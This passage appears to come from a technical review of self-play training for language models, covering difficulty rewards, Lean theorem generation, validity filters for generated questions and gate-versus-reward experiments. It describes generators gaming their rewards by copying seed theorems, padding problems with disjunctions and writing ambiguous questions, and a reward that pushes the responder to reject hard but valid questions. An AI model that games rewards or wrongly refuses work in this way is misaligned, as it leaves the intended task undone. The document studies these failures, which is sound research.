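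The other way, which Wei and colleagues call tunnel vision, needs no randomness and no control over the tests. The generator finds one setting that controls difficulty and keeps adjusting it. In long multiplication, for example, it can add digits until the pass rate is right, then add more when the responder improves. Every question is valid and has a correct answer, but the responder practises only multiplication. Wei and colleagues expect learning to stop eventually, because no responder can become perfect at multiplications of unlimited length.

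Chaining tasks together has the same effect. Suppose the responder must get every step of a chain right and succeeds at each step 90% of the time. It then passes a 13-step chain about a quarter of the time. If practice raises its success rate to 99% per step, the generator can lengthen the chain to 135 steps, which brings the pass rate back to about a quarter and leaves the generator's reward almost unchanged. The responder now makes a tenth as many errors per step, but it has learned only one narrow skill, and the reward doesn't encourage the generator to move on to another.

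### How far the argument reaches

This argument is about what a sufficiently capable generator could do, and Wei and colleagues don't report seeing either strategy in training. They suggest that a generator with no awareness of its own situation might never discover the random-outcome strategy, even if it is extremely capable in other ways.

Their generator also seems to have responded only weakly to the difficulty reward. When they replaced it with a reward of +1 for passing the validity checks and −1 for failing them, the responder did almost as well. They suspect that a single pass rate from eight attempts is too noisy for the generator to learn which features of a bug made it hard. If so, 150 training steps may have been too few for the generator to learn to exploit the reward, and the lack of exploitation is little evidence that a longer run or a stronger signal would also avoid it.

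A simpler failure did come from the instructions. A generator with only a basic prompt to introduce bugs tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. The responder improved more when the generator's prompt included instructions to remove substantial pieces of code. It improved most when some prompts also included instructions to undo past changes from the repository's history. Over the whole run, the full system gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks of real software problems.

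Wei and colleagues recommend stopping training well before the generator finds its best strategy, because that strategy is bad for the responder. In chess or Go, by contrast, more self-play tends to produce better play, because each side gains by finding the other's weaknesses. The generator should base its tasks on large and varied real data, such as code repositories, and stay close to the strategy in its initial instructions. It can still learn to pass validity checks and to judge difficulty roughly.

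They also advise against using self-play to improve a model's natural language unless training keeps returning to current human language. If two models are trained only to understand each other, nothing keeps their writing close to how people write. This advice matters most for preference training, where the answers are prose, but their experiments were all in code. They didn't test whether any of these measures prevents random outcomes or tunnel vision.

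### Disjunctions in Lean

In a much longer run, Bailey and colleagues observed a collapse that resembles tunnel vision. They designed their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), to prove as many of 3,323 target theorems as possible. The theorems are school to undergraduate mathematics problems that earlier work had translated automatically into Lean. The responder, the generator and a third role, the guide, all start from the same 7-billion-parameter prover.

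In each round, the responder attempts every target eight times. For each target it has never proved, the generator sees the target and writes one related theorem that should be easier. The responder also attempts this theorem eight times. The difficulty part of the generator's reward is zero if every attempt fails or if the pass rate $s$ is among the top 30% in the batch. Otherwise it is $1-s$. The main run lasted about 200 rounds and produced more than 6 billion tokens.

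Bailey and colleagues also trained a version of the generator on only the difficulty part of the reward. After about 4 million outputs, it began to produce many more theorems with usable pass rates, but their conclusions were long and convoluted. The share of conclusions containing a disjunction ("A or B or C") rose above 80%, compared with less than 10% among the targets. Conclusions grew to nearly ten times the average length of the targets' conclusions.

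The Lean compiler checked every proof, so wrong labels can't explain this. A likelier explanation is that disjunctions make difficulty easy to adjust. To prove "A or B or C", the responder needs to prove only one clause, so adding a clause never makes a true theorem false. A generator can therefore add clauses until at least one is provable, while the others make that one harder to find. Adding clauses would then make the problem harder without requiring a new skill, as adding digits does in long multiplication.

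The responder had more usable training problems than under the full method, but it proved fewer of the targets. Anyone comparing the two runs by the number of generated problems with intermediate pass rates would have misjudged which was going better.

### What the guide adds

The guide is a language model that reads the target and the generated theorem and gives three marks. Relevance runs from 0 to 5, complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary premises and 0 if not. If complexity is 3 or 4, the guide's score is zero. Otherwise it is

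$$R_{\text{guide}} = \max\big(0,\; \text{relevance} + (2-\text{complexity}) + (1-\text{redundancy})\big)$$

A theorem with relevance 4, complexity 1 and no redundant premises scores 6. The generator's reward is this score multiplied by the difficulty part, so a theorem must do reasonably well on both. With the guide, conclusion lengths and the share of disjunctions stayed close to those of the targets throughout training.

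That result is weaker evidence for self-guidance than it may seem, because Bailey and colleagues developed the rubric by hand. They repeatedly ran a long test, read the generated problems, and told the guide to mark down the flaws they found. The final rubric explicitly mentions disjunctions, and several unrelated "or" clauses are enough to reduce the score to zero. The experiment therefore shows that a fixed language model can suppress a failure that people have already found and described, but not that it would detect a new one.

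Bailey and colleagues expect that a frozen guide will not be enough for the hardest problems, because the kinds of theorem that help will change as the responder improves. They suggest training the guide on records of which generated problems soon led to a proof of the target.

They also removed other parts of the method. The percentages below are estimates of the share of targets that each version would eventually solve:

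| Version | Generator sees unsolved targets | Guide | Generator trains | Targets solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | Yes | Yes | 67.1% |
| No guide | Yes | No | Yes | 65.5% |
| Frozen generator | Yes | No | No | Fewer than with no guide, but more than with reinforcement learning alone |
| No conditioning | No | No | Yes | No more than with reinforcement learning alone |

Without conditioning on a target, the generator received a fixed request for an interesting theorem from any area of mathematics, and only the difficulty reward shaped what it wrote. It produced many hard, provable theorems, but they did not help the responder solve the targets. This version also lacked the guide, so it should be compared with the no-guide version, which did substantially better. Showing the generator a target seems to have mattered more than having a guide judge the result.

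The full method's estimated limit is 7% higher than that of the best reinforcement-learning baseline, which trains only on the targets. Removing the guide lowers the result by 1.6 points, which is less than half of the gain whether the 7% is relative or in percentage points. In this experiment, the frozen generator, which couldn't collapse, did worse than the one that adapted and then partly collapsed by drifting into disjunctions.

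The limits come from fitting an S-shaped curve to the share of targets solved so far and extending it. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the main curve to random halves of the data, the limit had a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Dropping the last 30% of the run lowered the limit by 1.6%, about as much as removing the guide did. They advise caution about differences below 1.1%. These checks measure only how well the curve fits a given run, and a second training run might differ by more. But the evidence for the guide is a little stronger than the fitted limits suggest, because the full method was ahead of the no-guide version throughout training.

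A target counts as solved if the responder has ever proved it, and the responder also trains on the targets, so the percentages don't directly measure performance on held-out human prompts. The same caution applies to a comparison with a related 671-billion-parameter prover. After 6.3 million generated outputs, the 7-billion-parameter responder had solved more of the targets than the larger model could in four attempts at each, but the larger model had not trained on them.

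### Rewarding the effect on the responder

The guide scores problems on how useful they look. A reward could instead measure whether training on them improves the responder. The most direct way is to train a copy of the responder on some generated problems, test the copy on a reference set and reward the generator for any improvement, as the existing method SOAR does. A task with random outcomes should earn nothing under this reward, apart from chance variation in the test, because training on it doesn't improve the responder.

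The drawback is that this takes a lot of compute. *CompassPlay* (2026) reports a reimplementation of SOAR in which each step needed 16 short training runs. Those runs produced only two to four different reward values for 256 problems, because every problem in a group received the same reward. Twenty steps took 109 GPU-hours, and the responder ended with lower coding accuracy than it started with. This was a single run that differed from the original recipe in five ways, so it is weak evidence against SOAR itself.

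CompassPlay's own method estimates the improvement without training a copy. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\theta)$ be the responder's average loss on a set of reference solutions, which is low when the responder gives those solutions a high probability. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of its loss on a verified solution to generated problem $x$. A small training step of size $\eta$ on that solution would lower the reference loss by approximately

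$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\theta)-\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\theta-\eta\, g(x)) \approx \eta\,\langle g(x), g_{\text{ref}}\rangle$$

where $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the gradient of the reference loss. The product on the right also grows when $g(x)$ is merely large, so the generator's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if training on the problem would push the responder's weights in the same direction as training on the reference solutions, and 0 if the directions are unrelated. Only problems with mixed results are eligible. Pass rate therefore still decides which problems can earn the reward, but no longer how much they earn.

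In the coding experiment, one model with 7 billion parameters was both generator and responder in Absolute Zero's training loop. The reference set was 32 human-written mathematics problems with solutions, which the generator never saw. Three runs with the new reward averaged 58.4% on coding benchmarks, against 56.9% for Absolute Zero's difficulty reward. On mathematics benchmarks, the new reward averaged 50.4% and the difficulty reward 47.7%.

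The coding gain is large compared with the variation between runs. The mathematics gain is less certain because it is only about 1.5 times its standard error. A single run in which the generator received no training of its own averaged 48.0% on mathematics, so the difficulty reward may have added nothing to the mathematics gain.

The new reward also takes more computation. When each method had 69 GPU-hours, the advantage shrank to 1.0 points on coding and 0.7 on mathematics. Part of the gain may come from the human information in the 32 reference problems, which the difficulty reward had no access to, rather than from a better way to judge generated problems.

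### Copying the reference

The Lean experiment used the same 3,323 targets as Bailey and colleagues, with one run per method. The generator was given a theorem that the responder had already proved, called the seed, and wrote a related one. The reference was the responder's own proof of the seed. This let the generator earn reward in a new way, by copying the seed, which gives the responder no new practice. A copy has nearly the same proof as the seed, so its gradient points in nearly the same direction as the reference gradient, and the cosine between them is close to 1.

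The generator learned to copy its seed theorems. By round 75, 96% of its eligible theorems overlapped heavily with their seeds. In an audit at round 39, 77.5% were identical to the seed except for theorem and variable names. Under the plain difficulty reward, the rate of heavy overlap had fallen below 1% by round 40.

*CompassPlay* corrects this by multiplying the cosine by a novelty factor, which is 1 minus the share of tokens that the theorem and its seed have in common. Copying stayed below 0.5% from round 60 on. The corrected method needed 93 rounds to solve as many targets as the difficulty reward solved in 150, which saved 40% of the GPU-hours. By round 150, however, it had solved just 21 more targets than the difficulty reward (2,031 against 2,010).

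Between rounds 15 and 115, the corrected reward was ahead of the difficulty reward by an average of 13.6 targets. The reward with novelty but no cosine was behind by 7.9, while the one with the cosine but no novelty was ahead by 3.1, even though most of the theorems generated under it were copies. If a generator that mostly renames solved theorems can match one with a difficulty reward, the generated theorems may have contributed little in either run. Differences this small could also come from chance.

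The coding version avoided the problem by keeping the reference solutions out of the generator's prompts. This makes direct copying much harder, but it also gives up what seemed to help most in Bailey and colleagues' experiment, which was letting the generator see the theorem it was supposed to help with.

### When the range of problems keeps growing

Whether a loop escapes a narrow family of problems may also depend on how problems relate to one another. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) models theorems as points in a network, where two theorems are linked if every prover of a given type is about as likely to prove one as the other. Its simplest generator starts from a theorem with a known proof and moves to a linked one at random. The responder can probably prove the new theorem some of the time, so the system collects proofs and trains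 on them.

Chen and Li prove that the number of theorems the responder can prove grows exponentially if the network is well connected. The condition is that, for every finite set of theorems, at least a fraction $1/\kappa$ of the links from its members lead outside the set. If training fails on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the theorems it covers, the lower bound on the number of provable theorems grows in each round by a factor of

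$$\left(\frac{1-\epsilon}{1-\frac{1}{2\kappa^2}}\right)^2$$

For example, if half the links always lead outside ($\kappa=2$) and training fails on 5% of theorems, the bound grows by about 18% per round.

A growing count doesn't rule out tunnel vision, since a responder can also add to it by proving ever longer arithmetic statements. Chen and Li raise this objection themselves, citing two earlier theorem-proving systems. STP needed filters to remove inelegant, artificially complicated theorems, and Minimo's generator produced longer statements instead of deeper ones.

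They therefore propose a second measure, the number of theorems within a few links of something the responder can prove. For example, a responder that can prove three theorems in each of two clusters is within reach of more new theorems than one that can prove six in a single cluster.

The difference matters when the network consists of dense clusters with few links between them. Suppose each cluster has 100 theorems, and each theorem has one link to each of four neighbouring clusters. A random step leaves the cluster only about 4% of the time. Chen and Li's generator looks a few steps ahead and prefers neighbours that lead to different parts of the network, so in this example it would leave about 80% of the time.

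The framework describes what a well-behaved generator could achieve, but Chen and Li don't test it on a language model. It assumes that the generator can list the theorems linked to any other theorem, although these links depend on how every prover of the given type would perform. The generator also follows a fixed rule that doesn't adapt to the current responder. Because it has no reward to maximise, nothing encourages it to stay in one cluster. A difficulty reward, by contrast, is just as high when a generator stays in a cluster as when it leaves.

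## How do unanswerable prompts enter training, and can they be filtered out?

An unanswerable question can earn R-Zero's full difficulty reward if the responder's answers split, as they might for the rectangle with a missing side length. The split can persist even as the responder improves. Consider this question:

> Two cyclists are 30 km apart. One rides at 10 km/h and the other at 20 km/h. After how many hours do they meet?

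The question doesn't give the cyclists' directions. They meet after 1 hour if they ride towards each other, or after 3 hours if the faster cyclist is chasing the slower one. If five of ten answers are 1 hour, four are 3 hours and one is that they never meet, the agreement rate is one half and the question receives the full reward. Better mathematics doesn't resolve the disagreement, because even a responder that never makes an arithmetic error has to guess the directions.

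The filter that Huang and colleagues built into R-Zero keeps a question if its most common answer appears three to seven times in ten attempts. It often misses unanswerable questions, because ten answers spread over four or fewer values always include at least three that match. The upper limit doesn't help much, since a question still passes 89% of the time when each answer is equally likely to be either of two values.

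### An audit of R-Zero's questions

To measure how common such questions become, Li and colleagues reran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base, sampled 200 generated questions from each of five rounds, and asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to judge whether each was valid. The share judged valid fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. Among the round-five questions that passed the agreement filter, only 27.64% were judged valid.

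The filter therefore made the training data worse in this respect. Before filtering, there were 60.5 invalid questions for every 39.5 valid ones, a ratio of 1.53. Afterwards the ratio was 72.36 to 27.64, or 2.62. Dividing the second ratio by the first shows how much more likely an invalid question was to pass:

$$\frac{72.36/27.64}{60.5/39.5} \approx 1.7$$

The exact size of this effect is uncertain. A share of 27.64% matches 34 valid questions out of 123, and if those are the actual counts, sampling error alone allows a ratio from about 1.3 to 2.3. The direction makes sense because the filter removes questions to which the responder gives the same answer nearly every time, and many of those are probably easy, valid ones.

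A stricter minimum for agreement would remove more invalid questions, but also more hard ones. *OpenSIR* (2025), which describes another self-play method for mathematics, compares different minimum solve rates. Lowering the minimum from 0.5 to 0.1 made the problems moderately harder, reducing GPT-5's solve rate from 89.82% to 78.31%, but it reduced the share of valid problems much more, from 70.82% to 42.31%. However, a problem counted as valid if GPT-5's most common answer matched the method's own reference answer, so the drop also includes good problems with wrong reference answers.

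Missing information was not the main flaw in R-Zero's questions. Li and colleagues classified 1,317 invalid questions from the responder's training data over the five rounds:

| Flaw | Share of invalid questions |
|---|---|
| Contradictory conditions | 28.9% |
| No solution | 27.5% |
| Ambiguity | 23.9% |
| Missing information | 13.7% |
| Poorly formed | 5.5% |
| Other | 0.5% |

Contradictory prompts can also lead to conflicting answers. Asked for the area of a right-angled triangle with sides of 5, 6 and 9 cm, a responder might multiply the two shorter sides and halve the result, or ignore the right angle and use all three lengths. The two methods give different areas.

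The audit also separates invalid questions from wrong answers to valid ones, which R-Zero's falling label accuracy couldn't do. In round ten, 49.0% of R-Zero's questions were valid, somewhat more than in round five, but the responder's most common answer was correct for only 2.06% of them. Li and colleagues counted missing answers and unresolved cases as wrong, so the figure may be low partly because the responder no longer gave usable answers. Either way, removing every invalid question at that stage would have left almost no correct labels to train on. Earlier training on invalid questions may have contributed to the low accuracy, but the audit can't show that.

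### Does repairing the questions help?

To test whether invalid questions cause harm, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. Both versions contained the same 766 valid questions. The remaining 507 were invalid in the original version. For the second version, GPT-5.6 Sol repaired them, keeping each question in the same area of mathematics and changing its difficulty as little as possible.

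The two models performed similarly at first and then diverged. By the end, the model trained on the repaired set averaged 49.91 on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.54 for the model trained on the original set. The untrained base model scored 46.17 in the same paper, so training on the original questions raised the average by only 0.37 points, although three in five of them were valid.

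This is better evidence than a correlation between falling validity and falling scores, but it doesn't isolate the harm done by invalid questions. The repaired set has 507 more usable problems, so some of the 3.37-point difference may come from the extra training data. A third model trained on only the 766 valid questions would separate the two effects. Repair probably changes the labels as well, because the responder's vote can produce a correct label only if the question has a definite answer. Rewriting by a stronger model may also make questions clearer in ways unrelated to validity.

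If GPT-5.6 Sol misjudged the same share of questions in every round, the reported percentages would be wrong, but the decline over five rounds would remain. If it tended to reject long or difficult questions, however, it could exaggerate the decline, because R-Zero's questions became much longer during training in the experiments of Yu and colleagues. When GPT-5.6 Sol labelled training data for Li and colleagues' own method, its instructions included a category for questions it couldn't judge reliably, and those counted as invalid. Human judgments of a random sample from each round would show whether this bias exists.

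The benchmark scores don't depend on the annotator's idea of validity, so the repair result is more reliable in that respect. But it comes from one 4-billion-parameter base model, with a single final score for each version. It supports the claim that replacing invalid questions with valid ones can help a model of this kind, but it can't show how much of R-Zero's decline came from invalid questions or whether a larger model's scores would fall as much.

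### Teaching the responder to reject questions

R-Quest, the method that Li and colleagues propose, keeps R-Zero's loop but first teaches the responder to recognise invalid questions. The preparation has two steps:

1. **Label questions.** GPT-5.6 Sol classifies questions from the first five rounds of R-Zero as valid or invalid and separately solves the valid ones. After a review of the answers, 1,943 questions remain for training, of which 1,141 are invalid. Another 297 are held out for testing.
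2. **Train the responder.** For 15 steps, the responder learns to give either a mathematical answer or the word INVALID. A correct answer or a correct rejection earns 1, and rejecting a valid question costs 0.5. Other wrong answers earn 0, and leaving the answer out costs 0.1.

The penalty is there because most of the training questions are invalid. Without it, a responder that rejected everything would earn an average of 0.59. The penalty lowers that to 0.38, but it doesn't remove the incentive to reject difficult questions. Let $q$ be the probability that a question is invalid, given what the responder can tell about it, and $c$ the chance of answering correctly if it is valid. Rejecting the question earns more on average than answering it when

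$$q - 0.5(1-q) > c(1-q), \quad\text{or}\quad q > \frac{c+0.5}{c+1.5}$$

If the responder is certain to solve a valid version of the question, rejecting it has a higher expected reward than answering only when $q$ is above 0.6. This threshold falls to one third if the responder has no chance of solving a valid version. The responder is instructed not to reject a question merely because it is difficult, but the reward favours rejecting difficult questions when there is a reasonable chance that they are flawed.

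The trained responder then takes part in the loop, where it affects both roles:

1. **Vote on validity.** The responder attempts each generated question nine times, with permission to answer INVALID. If more than half of the attempts do so, the question fails.
2. **Reward the generator.** A failed question earns one half minus the share of INVALID responses, which is always negative. For a question that passes, the responder writes ten new solutions, and the generator earns the smaller of the agreement rate and one minus that rate. It earns nothing, however, if a separate check finds that the question repeats another.
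3. **Filter the training data.** The updated generator writes new questions, and the same vote removes those judged invalid. An agreement filter like R-Zero's then keeps questions with rates from 0.3 to 0.8.
4. **Replay labelled examples.** One tenth of the responder's training data in each round comes from the original labelled set, so that it keeps its ability to reject invalid questions.

On the 297 held-out questions, R-Quest's round-ten responder rejected 86.36% of the invalid ones, while R-Zero's responders never rejected more than 26.14%. R-Quest's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on valid and invalid questions, rose from 64.80% before the loop to 72.93% in round ten. The two round-ten figures imply that the responder wrongly rejected 40.5% of the valid questions.

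Even a gate this inaccurate could be useful. At these rates, filtering a pool like R-Zero's in round five would raise the share of valid questions from 39.5% to about 74%. This estimate is rough because the held-out test used one response per question, while the gate takes a vote over nine, which evens out random mistakes but not those the responder makes consistently. The valid questions that the gate rejects may also be the hardest ones, which would remove useful practice and make the generator less likely to write more of them.

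GPT-5.6 Sol judged 88.0% of R-Quest's questions valid in round one, and between 94.5% and 97.5% from round four on. These figures are partly circular because GPT-5.6 Sol's labels were also used to train the responder what to reject, and the responder's votes were used to train the generator. The generator may have learned GPT-5.6 Sol's standard of validity, including any mistakes in it.

The benchmark results avoid this circularity. After ten rounds, R-Quest's responder averaged 51.92 in mathematics, while R-Zero's had fallen to 34.60. Validity feedback made little difference at first, with a best score over the first five rounds of 51.64 for the full method and 50.27 without the feedback. But without it, the responder's performance collapsed late in the ten-round run. Removing the repetition check caused a milder decline, and the responder stayed above the base model.

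R-Quest makes no calls to a stronger model once the loop begins, but it still depends on knowledge that GPT-5.6 Sol supplied beforehand. The initial training alone raised the mathematics average by only 0.9 points, so it doesn't directly account for most of the gain. But in every round, the responder also practises on examples replayed from a set that includes 802 valid questions with verified answers, which R-Zero never has. Some of R-Quest's stability may come from these correct answers rather than better judgments about validity.

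Keeping the validity judge up to date may also matter. A version with a frozen judge scored 49.93 in mathematics, slightly below the version with no validity feedback, but it did better than that version in coding and general reasoning. All of these differences are below one point.

### What different checks certify

R-Quest checks whether the responder can find a flaw in the question. Other methods check, for example, whether a program runs or an answer is correct, and each can accept questions that are invalid or useless in ways it doesn't test for.

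| Check | What a pass establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement filter | The responder's answers are neither nearly uniform nor widely scattered | Questions with a few competing answers |
| Vote by a trained responder | Most attempts did not end in a rejection | Flaws that the responder consistently overlooks |
| Code execution | The program runs and produces the recorded output | Faulty tests, or a description that doesn't match the program |
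| Proof compilation | The proof establishes the formal statement | Contradictory premises, or a pointless statement |
| Algebra software, with the generator's answer | The answer is correct | Needless complexity |
| Language-model judge, with the generator's answer | The judge found no flaw | Errors that the judge overlooks |
| Answering from the generator's documents | The documents lead to the intended answer | Other correct answers outside those documents |

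Execution gives the firmest evidence when the program itself is the task. Absolute Zero, for example, uses a code executor to check its generator's tasks and the responder's answers. If the task is "What does this program print for the input 7?", running a deterministic program gives the answer. If the generator also writes a description in English, that description can leave out a condition even when the program runs without error.

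Contradictory premises, the most common flaw in R-Zero's questions, could survive both translation into Lean and proof compilation. A theorem with contradictory premises is true in Lean because anything follows from a contradiction, so the compiler will accept a proof that derives the conclusion from them. If nobody has proved a theorem, compilation also can't show whether it is false or only too hard for the responder.

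### When the generator supplies the answer

A generator can show that a problem is solvable by providing a solution, as long as the solution is easier to check than to find. Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026) apply this to integration in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*. In their method, VHG, the generator writes a function $f$ to integrate and a proposed antiderivative $F$. SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics, differentiates $F$ and checks that the result equals $f$. The generator's reward is one minus the responder's pass rate if the check succeeds, and zero otherwise.

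This keeps impossible problems from earning the zero-sum reward, because a problem that the responder always fails is rewarded only if it has a known solution. Over three rounds of VHG, verified problems that the responder never solved rose from 4.6% to 7.0% to 8.7% of the generated pool. The generator earns a reward for these problems, although the responder can't learn from them yet.

The generator first learned to write valid problems and then to make them harder, which suggests that the check worked as intended. In the first 50 training steps, the share of valid pairs rose from 30.6% to 65.2%, while the responder's pass rate on valid problems rose slightly. Over the next 150 steps, the share of valid pairs reached 75.5% and the pass rate fell from 42.0% to 17.6%.

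On competition-level integrals, VHG's 4-billion-parameter responder improved from 28.8% to 51.0% in three rounds. R-Zero's responder scored 30.7% in its best round overall, and ordinary GRPO without a trained generator reached 38.8%, or 42.9% with additional fine-tuning data. VHG's generator also received example problems from a textbook and some initial training in writing problems, so the checker may not explain the whole advantage over R-Zero.

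A SymPy check doesn't show whether a correct problem is worth solving. The average number of symbols and operations in VHG's valid problems grew from 24 to 44 over the three rounds, while the nesting depth of the operations grew only from 6.2 to 7.2. Some of the extra difficulty may therefore have come from longer expressions instead of new ideas, as when a multiplication problem is given more digits.

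Few areas of mathematics have a test as convenient as differentiation. For general mathematics, Lai and colleagues first apply fixed rules that reject malformed output, trivial copies, and missing or multiple final answers. A language model then judges the problem, the answer and whether they match. With this check, the responder's average rose from 56.8% to 69.0%, and it beat R-Zero on every benchmark except GSM8K, a set of primary-school problems. Li and colleagues identify the judge as GPT-5.4, a much stronger model than the one in training. A flawed problem that passes the judge can earn the full reward, because the responder will "fail" to give the supposed answer.

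A question can have a known intended answer and still not determine it. *ReverseMath* (2026) describes a method that hides a value from an existing problem and asks for it, so the intended answer is known. If the original problem sets $x = 3$ and asks for $x^2$, the reversed one might say that $x^2 = 9$ and ask for $x$. The intended answer is 3, but −3 also fits. The method therefore asks a language model to solve each candidate, or to report that the answer isn't unique or that the text reveals it. It keeps the problem only if the model's answer equals the hidden value. This check can catch ambiguity, but it also rejects any valid problem that the model can't solve.

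### Answering from the generator's own documents

Questions about facts need another approach, because no algebra program can check them. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to write and answer questions using a search engine. As the generator, the model starts with an answer, such as the name of a castle, searches for facts connected with it, and writes a question that should lead to it.

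In the check, a model receives all the documents the generator found and answers the question without searching. The question passes if the model gives the intended answer. The responder then makes five attempts using its own searches, without being given those documents, and the generator's reward is the share of attempts that fail. The responder may fail because the evidence is hard to find or because there is no adequate evidence, and the check separates these cases.

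It also lets the generator exploit the reward with ambiguous questions. One question was just "Temptations singer", and the intended answer was Otis Williams, a founding member of the group. The generator had retrieved a document about him, so the answer seemed obvious during the check. A responder searching on its own could equally answer David Ruffin, who also sang with the group. Such a question passes the check and then earns the generator a reward whenever the responder names a different singer.

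Lu and colleagues try to prevent this by adding unrelated documents, taken from the generator's searches for other questions. They tested different numbers on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Version | General questions | Questions needing several steps |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| Check, no unrelated documents | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| Check, 1 unrelated document | 58.5 | 36.9 |
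| Check, 4 unrelated documents | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| Check, 7 unrelated documents | 57.8 | 35.9 |

Every version of the check improved the general score by at least eight points. The evidence is weaker for multi-step questions, where only the version with four unrelated documents clearly beat training without the check. Lu and colleagues suggest that too many documents confuse the model doing the checking. But the scores don't rise and fall smoothly with the number of documents, and each average has a sampling error of a little over one point, so the advantage of using four may be partly luck.

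Unrelated documents also expose some bad questions better than others. If the generator found five biographies and asked who was born earliest, another biography could reveal that the question depends on the chosen five. To expose "Temptations singer", the added documents would have to include one about another member of the group, which is unlikely if they come from random searches. Searching for alternative answers would test uniqueness more directly, though it would take more work.

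About half of the generator's questions passed the check by the end of training, up from almost none at the start. Lu and colleagues accept that the check also rejects some valid questions. Their design has the responder do the checking, but their experiments used a 32-billion-parameter model by default. Like VHG for general mathematics and R-Quest's labelling stage, this check used a model stronger than most of those it helped to train.

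In another experiment, Lu and colleagues gave the generator a reward of −0.1 for each invalid question, instead of zero. The harsher penalty made its output more random, and the share of valid questions fell towards zero. The responder's reward still kept rising, because it was training repeatedly on a stock of old questions.

R-Quest also gives negative rewards for invalid questions, but it does not show this collapse. The difference may lie in how the generators learn. GRPO compares each question's reward with those of others in its group, so an invalid question can become less likely even if its reward is zero. Lu and colleagues updated their generator on each question separately, so a reward of zero caused no change. A negative reward made the generator less likely to repeat a failed question but did not show it what to write instead.

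### Can an open-ended request be valid?

All these checks assume that a good question has an answer to compare with, which requests for advice, stories or letters usually lack. Under R-Quest's labelling instructions, meaningful but open-ended questions count as invalid. That makes sense for a mathematics responder whose reward depends on one answer, but it would exclude much of what people ask a general assistant to do. Huang and colleagues describe open-ended tasks such as creative writing and dialogue as a significant obstacle for R-Zero.

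For these requests, disagreement between responses isn't evidence that the request is flawed, since ten letters of condolence can all differ and all be good. A more suitable definition is that a request is valid if a competent reader can understand what it asks for, its conditions can all be met together, and better responses can be distinguished from worse ones. "Write a comforting letter to a colleague whose father has died" meets this standard. "Write a poem of exactly ten words with twelve words in each line" doesn't, because no poem can satisfy both conditions.

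Prompts with missing information are harder to classify. "Summarise the attached report" can't be carried out if nothing is attached, but people do send such messages, and a good response would point out that the report is missing. "Plan a birthday party for my daughter" leaves out her age and the budget, but a responder could ask about them or state assumptions. A filter that removed every incomplete request would leave the responder with no practice at asking for clarification. Removing questions with false premises, such as "Why does moonlight make hair grow faster?", would likewise leave it with no practice at giving the best response, which is to correct the premise.

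Validity therefore depends partly on the judge. A request with a false premise can be good training material if the judge rewards correcting the premise, but harmful if the judge prefers a confident explanation. One possible test is whether several people, shown pairs of responses, agree on which is better. Frequent disagreement would suggest that the request gives the judge no stable standard to apply, although it might also reflect reasonable differences in taste. Li, Lai, Lu and their colleagues worked with tasks that have reference answers, so their results don't show how well a filter based on this broader definition would work.

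## Does stability depend more on filtering the data or on the reward?

When a generator writes bad prompts, a data gate can keep them out of the training pool, or a better reward can limit the damage they do once in it. Most attempts to stabilise these loops have adjusted the reward. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue that the gate matters more. In their Python experiments, training led to learning with a strict gate and to collapse without one, whichever reward they tried.

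### Separating the gate from the reward

Their experiment follows the design of *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), in which one language model plays both roles. As the generator, it writes a short Python program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to find the output. As the responder, it predicts the output, finds an input that gives a known output, or reconstructs the program from examples. The interpreter checks the answer.

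Absolute Zero both excludes invalid tasks and penalises the generator for them, so its success doesn't show which of the two matters. It admits a task only if the program runs without errors, avoids a list of risky packages and gives the same output on two runs. The generator's reward for a valid task is one minus the responder's pass rate, or zero if the pass rate is 0 or 1, and it loses a point for an invalid task. Trained without any human-written tasks, a 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 5.0 points on coding benchmarks and 15.2 on mathematics.

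Pu and colleagues varied the data filter, or gate, and the reward separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the outputs of Python programs. The gate lets a program into the pool only if it runs successfully and gives the same output twice. Without the gate, any response in a readable format enters.

The responder's reward has two versions. The grounded version gives 1 if the answer matches the interpreter's output and 0 otherwise. The self-consistency version samples 16 answers and scores each by the fraction of the 16 that match it. If 12 of the answers are 7, each of those gets 0.75, whether or not the program prints 7.

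The generator's reward is one minus the responder's pass rate, and it also has two versions. The grounded version compares the responder's answers with the interpreter's output, while the other compares them with the output the generator claimed for its program. Unlike Absolute Zero's reward, neither version makes an exception for a pass rate of zero, so a task the responder always fails gets the highest reward.

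Pu and colleagues built a small artificial language and repeated the experiment in it to rule out causes specific to Python. The language has 15 operators and two integer variables. For example, ITE(GT(x, y), SUB(x, y), ABS(y)) means "if x is greater than y, take x minus y, otherwise take the absolute value of y", and equals 3 when x is 5 and y is 2. Every expression that can be evaluated has exactly one integer value. The gate for this task rejects expressions that fail on any of 25 small test inputs, such as DIV(x, y), which fails when y is zero.

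| Generator's reference | Responder's reward | Gate | Python accuracy | Twin accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Interpreter | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Interpreter | Self-consistency | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Own claim | Self-consistency | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Interpreter | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Own claim | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Interpreter | Self-consistency | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
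| Own claim | Self-consistency | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, the gate made far more difference than the reward. With the gate, a responder rewarded only for agreeing with itself did nearly as well as one that had the true outputs, but without the gate, even true outputs didn't prevent collapse. The ungated models also got worse at predicting inputs and writing code, tasks they weren't trained on.

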